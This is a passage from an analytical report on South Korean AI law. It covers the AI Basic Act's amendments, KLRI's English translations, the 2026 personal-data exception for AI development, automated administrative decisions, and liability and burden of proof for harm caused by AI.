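The Ministry of Science and ICT replied that it had put promotion ahead of regulation and imposed only the minimum regulation necessary. It said it had consulted other ministries so that companies wouldn't have to satisfy two laws for the same product, and it expected the guidelines to make the duties clearer. It also promised advice and money towards the cost of certification and impact assessments.

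The activists and the companies can both be right, because very few businesses have high-impact duties under the guidelines, but those that do face a long checklist. The ministry's claim to have made things clearer holds up well for labelling and the 30-day answer, but is much weaker on who must protect whom.

### KLRI's English versions

KLRI has a more visible role in the act's English text. According to KLRI's history of its translation service, the Legislation Ministry translated Korean statutes itself before transferring the work to the institute. Foreign readers can now use the translations online for free.

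Each translation goes through ten steps. KLRI assigns a translator and an editor, and experts check the Korean original before the translation begins. Two rounds of correction follow, then reviews by a terminology committee and a native speaker, two more corrections, and publication. KLRI expects this to take about six months from the day a law takes effect, and sometimes longer. In 2021 Sangmo Lee, the head of KLRI's translation centre, wrote in *Practices and challenges in translating statutes using machine translation* that the institute had also begun to use machine translation.

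KLRI warns that its translations have no legal or official authority and are for reference only. A company that violates the Korean text therefore breaks the law even if it followed the English translation.

KLRI uses a guideline to keep its vocabulary consistent. Twelve experts, including American lawyers and professors of translation, wrote it in 2022, and KLRI announced it that October (KLRI 2022). The act has two English names because the Korean word 기본법 literally means "basic law", but the guideline's 2024 edition prescribes "framework act". That term fairly describes a statute that sets out principles and leaves much of the detail to other rules. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, used "framework act" in its own translation because it followed the KLRI guideline, but noted that "Basic Act" would be more literal. The headline of the Science Ministry's English announcement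 of the draft decree uses both names.

KLRI has published English versions of the original act, No. 20676, and of the act as amended in January 2026, No. 21311. Some of the differences come from the amendments, and others only from the translators:

| Term | KLRI, No. 20676 | KLRI, No. 21311 | CSET | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee in Article 7 | National Artificial Intelligence Committee | Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy | Translated before the change | Amendment |
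| 국내대리인 (Article 36) | domestic agent | domestic representative, or domestic agent | "Korean representative" in its summary | Wording |
| 신뢰 기반 조성 (chapter II and the act's title) | creation of foundation for trust | creation of foundation for trust | establishment of trust | Wording |
| 인공지능안전연구소 (Article 12) | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute | "AI safety research institute" in its summary | Wording |

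The second row has two entries for No. 21311 because KLRI has two English lists of the amended act's articles. One uses "domestic representative" and "AI training data", while the other, which prints the Korean alongside, uses "domestic agent" and "learning data" (KLRI, 2026). Both lists are of the same act with the same date, so these differences can't be amendments. They could mislead someone who compares the English versions to see what the Assembly changed, particularly a lawyer used to English law, where an agent can often make binding commitments for a company.

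New article numbers are more reliable evidence of change. Articles 17-2, 22-2 and 22-3, which cover help with the cost of using AI and AI research institutes, appear in both lists for No. 21311 but not in the one for No. 20676. Some of the changes may predate January 2026, because the Assembly had already amended the act once, on 1 October 2025.

### The amendments of 2026

The January amendment, dated two days before the act took effect, dealt mainly with promoting AI and did not fix the problems that Park and the companies had raised. The new structure of the National AI Strategy Committee and the support for specialists applied from 22 January. The ministry scheduled the other changes for 21 July because the decree had to be revised first.

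The ministry published that draft on 21 May. According to Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*, the draft widens the "AI-vulnerable" group, which can get help with the cost of AI products. The group already included people with disabilities, people aged 65 or older and people on low incomes. The ministry wanted to add women returning from career breaks, job seekers, farm and fishery workers, and employees of smaller companies outside the Seoul area. It argued that people who cannot afford the best AI services may fall behind.

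A longer list of AI-vulnerable groups may also have a small effect on regulation. Article 35 of the act, in Park's translation, requires impact assessments to take account of AI-vulnerable people, so assessors could have more groups to consider, although the assessments remain voluntary in practice.

The amended act also directs public bodies to give priority to AI products when they buy goods and services. If a purchase loses money, the officials responsible are not liable unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This gives officials less reason to avoid AI products, but also less reason to check them carefully before buying.

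A more fundamental revision may follow. In February 2026 the National AI Strategy Committee published the final version of its action plan, in which it criticized the act's regulatory provisions as lacking "clarity, equity, enforceability, and international consistency". The committee had considered postponing the act but settled for amending it later, partly because a delay would have required talks with the Assembly. It told the Science Ministry to prepare amendments that would protect affected persons instead of users, divide duties properly among developers, distributors and the businesses that use AI, and improve the transparency rules. In the meantime the ministry was to revise the decree and guidelines, for example by removing general-purpose models from the high-impact category.

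The ministry has set up a task force to amend the act. Park does not name its members, so it is unclear whether KLRI is one of them. Park also doubts that the bill will include all of the committee's requests.

Whatever happens to that bill, public bodies that use AI will have to carry out impact assessments from 28 February 2027, under a separate law of February 2026 on the use of AI and data in public administration.

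## 2024 to 2026: personal data, automated decisions and liability

The AI Basic Act leaves much of the law on AI to other statutes. Data protection law determines whether a company may train a model on personal data, administrative law determines when an authority may automate decisions on applications, and the law of damages determines who pays when an AI system causes harm. KLRI worked on all three areas between 2024 and 2026. Its most developed work is on training data, in the 241-page report *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing in AI Development*, dated 31 December 2025.

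### Why consent is not enough for developers

Under the Personal Information Protection Act, a company that has lawfully collected personal data for one purpose generally can't use it for another unless it gets fresh consent, has another legal basis, or first anonymises or pseudonymises the data. According to KLRI, developers' greatest complaint is that the legal basis other than consent is unclear. Asking many people for consent again is a burden, and pseudonymisation can remove the information a model should learn from. ZDNet Korea's *AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용* (2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, whose software has to learn from pedestrians' posture and small movements.

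The main alternative to consent is Article 15(1)6 of the act, which lets an organization process personal data if it needs to do so for a legitimate interest that clearly outweighs the rights of the person concerned. The processing must also be closely connected with that interest and stay within reasonable limits. A Korean comparison of copyright and data protection law, *인공지능의 데이터 학습은 공정한 이용이고 정당한 이익이 있는가?* (2025), divides the provision into three tests: a legitimate purpose, necessity, and a balance that clearly favours the organization.

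In a July 2024 guide, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), which enforces the act, accepted this basis for training on publicly available personal data. Its guide to generative AI, which Shin & Kim summarized in August 2025, also discusses this basis for public data. According to KLRI, the PIPC recommends that developers verify where their data came from, remove identifying and sensitive details, limit how much personal data the model memorizes, and filter prompts and outputs.

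Article 15(1)6 is much less useful for data that a company already holds, because Article 18 restricts reuse for new purposes and its exceptions do not include legitimate interests. Even with public web pages, developers have to judge the balance themselves and may learn only later that the PIPC or a court disagrees.

KLRI also expected the data protection act to conflict with the AI Basic Act, since two regulators could claim jurisdiction over the same case. It wanted the law to state that the data protection act takes priority wherever personal data is involved. In a law journal article on the two statutes, Hong Jong-hyun (2025) saw a similar risk of overlap and called for cooperation between the two systems.

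### What KLRI found abroad

Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, also allows processing for legitimate interests. Its test is slightly easier for developers to meet, because they may process the data unless the person's rights override their interest, while Korean law requires their interest to clearly override the person's rights. But KLRI concluded that the European provision also leaves developers unsure in advance whether a particular use is lawful.

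Article 59 of the EU AI Act lets developers in a regulatory sandbox reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only to develop, train and test a specific AI system. KLRI thinks this provision is far too narrow for building a general-purpose model, partly because developers must keep confirming that the original collection was lawful.

KLRI was more interested in Singapore, whose data protection act generally requires consent, with exceptions for business improvement and research. A company can use customer data without consent to improve its existing products, including with AI, or to do research, including commercial research. Neither exception applies if anonymised or pseudonymised data would be enough, or if the use might infringe people's rights. Companies decide whether an exception applies without asking the regulator first.

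KLRI found little to copy in the United States, which has no general federal data protection law. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to delete children's data and stop using it to improve their products, but only in individual cases.

Japan's AI promotion act had no data exception when KLRI was writing, but Japan amended its data protection law in July 2026. Hidaka Shun (2026), on the blog of the marketing company MenuMenu, describes a new exception for statistical work that covers sharing personal data and collecting sensitive data that is already public. The blog is not an ideal legal source. Companies must publish what they are doing and sign a written agreement with whoever supplies the data, but Hidaka found no advance review. The exception may not take effect until 2028.

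### The Korean exception for AI development

The PIPC wanted an exception well before KLRI's report. In January 2025 it announced a plan to let researchers use original data, with its approval, where pseudonymised data was not enough, according to Shin & Kim's *『2025년 개인정보보호위원회 주요 정책 추진계획』 발표 및 시사점* (2025). Min Byung-deok of the Democratic Party introduced a bill for AI development on 31 January, and Koh Dong-jin of the People Power Party introduced another on 13 March. KLRI's report analyses these two bills, so the conditions it sets out come from the legislators.

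A committee approved a merged version on 14 May 2026, and the full Assembly passed it on 20 August. The government promulgated it on 8 September as Act No. 21910, which takes effect on 9 March 2027, according to *AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행* (장, 2026).

The new Articles 28-12 to 28-15 let a company reuse lawfully collected data in its original form, without new consent, to develop or improve AI. BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), a law firm's note, sets out the conditions, all of which the company must meet:

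- Anonymised or pseudonymised data would make it difficult to develop the AI.
- The company has safeguards that meet standards set by decree, such as a secure environment for processing.
- The purpose includes the public interest, a benefit to society, or protecting the interests of the people in the data or of others. The risk of unjustly harming anyone's interests must also be manifestly low.

PIPC's English press release, *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), joins the difficulty of using pseudonymised data and the public interest with "or", as if either condition were enough. Anyone relying on this unofficial translation would think the exception is far wider than it is.

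The company also needs the PIPC's approval before it starts. ZDNet Korea reports that the PIPC will decide within 30 days, or within 15 if it has already handled a similar case. If the data is sensitive or the risk to people is high, the company must first submit a risk assessment. The PIPC can attach conditions, and it decides case by case which of the act's usual protections to lift, such as the limits on reuse, the duty to tell people where a company got their data, and the special rules on sensitive data. The PIPC must stop the processing if the company obtained approval dishonestly, breaks a condition, or fails to start within six months without good reason.

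Shin & Kim call this a de facto licensing system. A licence gives companies more certainty than Article 15(1)6 does, but it covers less. As BKL notes, the exception covers only reuse, so collecting new data or giving data to another company needs a separate legal basis.

KLRI favoured an exception in principle. It argued that Korea needed an alternative to rigid prior consent and should see personal data partly as an asset of the community. But it questioned whether developers needed the second route the bills offered, since they could already use pseudonymised data. It also asked whether a broad exception for AI might make the rest of the act ineffective, and whether anyone could judge "social interest" concretely.

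On the other hand, KLRI thought that most companies would find it very hard to show that pseudonymised data wouldn't work. The exception could therefore be both too vague and too hard to use. The PIPC might accept almost any social benefit, while companies without a large legal department might never apply.

KLRI recommended giving the PIPC more reviewers and a team to check on companies after approval. It also recommended privacy techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model without gathering all the data in one place, and differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individual records. It warned that companies might worry about their development plans if the PIPC published its decisions. The final law requires publication, including the applicant's name and a summary of any risk assessment.

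In January 2026 a coalition of civic groups and unions objected to the government's AI action plan, saying it treated the use of original personal data for a few AI companies as already settled. Lee (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI personal-data carve-out faces pushback ahead of expected passage* that they were still trying to stop the bill a week before the vote. The bill's supporters wanted to foster "sovereign AI", according to Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Act Amendment Allowing Use of Personal Data*.

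Privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min (2026) raises a different objection in *Trusting the regulator, not the rules*. Data protection law normally holds companies accountable within enforceable limits, while the amendment hands the decision to the regulator. Min asks, "Who supervises the supervisor?" Publication helps a little because outsiders can see what the PIPC has approved, but BKL's account mentions no right for people whose data is used to object before the PIPC decides.

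Much now depends on the decree. The PIPC's draft of November 2026 would require companies that use personal data to develop AI to name a person responsible and to destroy the data once they no longer need it, according to Segye Ilbo's *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* (2026). Segye Ilbo reported a day later that riskier projects would also need a prior risk assessment and strict access controls.

KLRI also examined a bill by Kim Tae-nyeon on the trade in training data, which covered standard contracts, valuation and quality certificates. KLRI's main concern was that the AI Basic Act, the data industry act and the data protection act should define "AI training data" in the same way.

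### Illustration: training a model on customer calls

Suppose a company that repairs household appliances has recorded 200,000 calls. It told callers that the recordings were for handling their complaints, and it now wants to use them to train a model to answer the phone.

The company can ask every caller for new consent and use the recordings of those who agree. Many won't reply, and those who do may not be typical. The company also has to consider its own staff, whose voices are on the recordings too.

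The company can transcribe the calls, pseudonymise the text by removing names, addresses and phone numbers, and use it for scientific research, which can be commercial under Korean law. This may well be enough for a text model. It is less suitable for a speech model, because a voice can identify someone and disguising it removes some of the information needed for training.

The PIPC's guides apply the legitimate interests basis to public data, but these calls are private. However, Article 15(3) of the act allows further use reasonably related to the original purpose. The company could argue that better complaint handling qualifies, but using the calls for a general phone assistant would be harder to defend.

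Under the regulatory sandbox, the government can suspend particular rules for two years, or four at most. In July 2026 it approved a service that detects phone fraud by comparing voices on the handset, according to *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (권, 2026). Kwon, a patent attorney, points out that the other people on the calls never applied to take part, and that the company remains liable for any damage. The case for suspending rules is weaker for an ordinary repair line than for a fraud detector.

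From March 2027 the company can apply to the PIPC for the new exception. Cheaper customer service would probably not be enough, since BKL advises applicants to show a public or social value beyond efficiency. An assistant for callers with speech impairments would have a better chance, because it has an obvious social benefit and needs the original voices. If callers had read out their resident registration numbers, the company would probably also need a risk assessment.

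So the company should try the transcripts first. If they work, it doesn't need the exception, and wouldn't qualify for it anyway.

### Decisions without an official

An automated disposition is a binding decision on a person's rights or duties that a public authority makes through a fully automated system. Article 20 of the General Act on Public Administration allows authorities to use such systems, including AI, where a statute provides for it. The article excludes decisions in which the authority has discretion.

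If the law requires an office to grant a permit to everyone who meets fixed conditions, a machine can check the conditions. If the office may refuse for reasons such as the character of the neighbourhood, an official has to decide. The distinction is less clear in practice, because even a fixed condition can contain a word like "safe" or "appropriate" that someone has to interpret.

KLRI's *Tasks of Public Law in Responding to Social Changes* (December 2024) discusses the automated approval of imported food, which it calls the first example under Article 20. A system can easily verify that an importer has filed the right documents for a familiar product. But deciding whether a food is safe may require judgment, in which case Article 20 could rule out automation. KLRI discusses how far the law determines the outcome and how much discretion remains, and argues that AI safety evaluations must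 balance efficiency with safety.

Article 20 covers only full automation, so it doesn't apply when an official approves whatever an AI system recommends. At a conference in October 2024, Lee Yoo-bong raised the wider problem that South Korea had no specific rules on how the state uses AI, and proposed legislation with procedural requirements for adopting, developing and operating such systems (KLRI, 2024). KLRI's notice of the talk doesn't list the individual requirements. The February 2026 law on AI in public administration has since supplied some of the missing rules.

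People have fewer rights over automated decisions made by the state than over those made by a company. Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, which Yang cites as the source of people's rights regarding AI, has applied since March 2024. It lets people refuse certain fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, or ask for an explanation. Jang Min-sun had suggested a right of refusal in 2018. But the article excludes automated dispositions under Article 20, so someone turned down by a government system has to use the ordinary objections, appeals and lawsuits. Administrative lawyers at a September 2026 seminar called for explanations and a way to object when the state uses AI, according to Electronic Times's *공공·행정 AI 활용, 설명성 갖추고 이의제기 가능해야* (2026).

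The data chapter of KLRI's public law report proposes defining profiling in law, giving it a legal basis, and extending the act's definition of those who process personal data to include operators of generative AI. It also recommends clarifying what counts as personal data and creating exceptions, though the published summary doesn't specify the exceptions. The chapter suggests removing the reference to human thoughts and emotions from the Copyright Act and protecting AI-generated works for a shorter time.

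### Why harm from AI is hard to prove

If a hospital diagnoses patients with a purchased AI system and the system misses a tumour, Article 750 of the Civil Act requires the patient to show that someone acted wrongfully, on purpose or through negligence, and that this caused the harm. The developer may have used poor training data, or the hospital may have chosen the wrong settings, but the patient can see neither the data nor the settings. The patient must also prove that a correct reading would have led to a better outcome.

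The Product Liability Act requires a defect but not fault. It defines a product as movable property, which includes a scanner with built-in software but arguably not software that a hospital uses online. Since 2018, courts have had to presume that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage if the victim shows that they used the product normally, that the cause lay within the manufacturer's exclusive control, and that such damage doesn't usually happen without a defect.

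These conditions suit a case about a toaster that catches fire better than one about an AI system. Even good diagnostic systems miss tumours, as good doctors do, so a missed tumour does not by itself show a defect. And if the hospital adjusted the system, the cause may not have been under the manufacturer's exclusive control.

Ko Yugang, a law professor at Seoul National University, described the general problem at a congress in June 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI-Related Damages Require Presumption of Causation* (2025), scholars there identified three obstacles to proof: AI systems are opaque, learn without direct human commands, and interact with other systems.

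Professors from outside KLRI gave the talks on liability at its conferences. In October 2024, Jeong Sin-dong of Hankuk University of Foreign Studies spoke about tort law and the EU's plans. In April 2025, Shin Ji-hye of the same university spoke about liability in developing and using AI (KLRI, 2025). The notices give little detail about what either professor argued.

At the April conference, KLRI researcher Jang Won-gyu discussed what the parties to an AI development contract should agree on. Such a contract can divide losses between a developer and a hospital, for example, but it doesn't bind the hospital's patients.

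Commenting on Shin's talk, Jeong Won-jun, the head of KLRI's AI team, said it is difficult to verify how an AI system reached a result because AI is unpredictable and hard to explain. Jeong wanted minimal rules set at the development stage, since control might be even harder once people were using the system. This argument is for preventing harm and doesn't settle who should have to prove what after harm occurs.

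### Who should carry the burden of proof

The EU has gone further than South Korea. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and courts can order companies to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes a defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes it once the victim has shown that it is likely. A separate 2022 proposal would have eased claims based on fault, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

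South Korea had its own AI liability bill of February 2023, translated in Digital Policy Alert's *Korea* (2023), but it lapsed when the Assembly's term ended. The bill would have made businesses liable when a breach of their duties on high-risk AI harmed a user. They could have avoided or reduced liability by proving, for example, that they were not at fault, that their AI had not caused the damage, or that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Users could also have demanded data to check whether the AI had disadvantaged them. If the business refused, a government committee could have ordered it to hand over the data within seven days.

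| Law or proposal | What the victim must show | Help with proof | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Product Liability Act | Defect, damage and causation | Presumption after the victim shows three facts | In force |
| Revised EU directive | Defect, damage and causation | Disclosure orders, and presumptions in complex cases | For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| EU AI liability proposal | Fault and damage | Disclosure for high-risk AI, and a presumed link between the fault and the AI's output | Withdrawn |
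| Korean bill of 2023 | Breach of duty and damage | Access to data, and the business must disprove fault | Lapsed |

The Korean bill protected only users, so a patient or job applicant harmed by someone else's AI system might have had no claim. Critics later found the same weakness in the AI Basic Act.

In a law journal article on AI and private law, Park Shin-uk (2025) finds that victims in South Korea have little chance of getting damages. German law has a general rule making people liable for breaking a statute meant to protect others, and Korean civil law has no equivalent. Park also thinks the EU directive's new definition of a product is so different that one can no longer simply compare the directive with the Korean act.

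The argument for helping victims is that companies have the evidence. They know how they trained the system and keep the logs, so they can explain a failure much more easily than a patient can. Developers also have less reason to prevent harm if victims can't win. The scholars at the Seoul congress suggested presuming negligence or causation under certain conditions, and orders to disclose technical information. They also wanted fair rules on exemptions and on how several liable companies should divide the compensation.

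But a presumption can make a company pay for harm it did not cause. The developer of the diagnostic system may be unable to prove what happened inside the hospital. Small companies may struggle to get insurance, and disclosure can expose trade secrets. A broad presumption could also discourage hospitals from using a system that misses fewer tumours than their doctors.

A narrower rule could avoid much of this. Courts could order companies to disclose their records and presume causation only against those that refused. Operators of high-impact AI already have to keep safety records, so the extra cost to them would be modest, but few systems count as high-impact.
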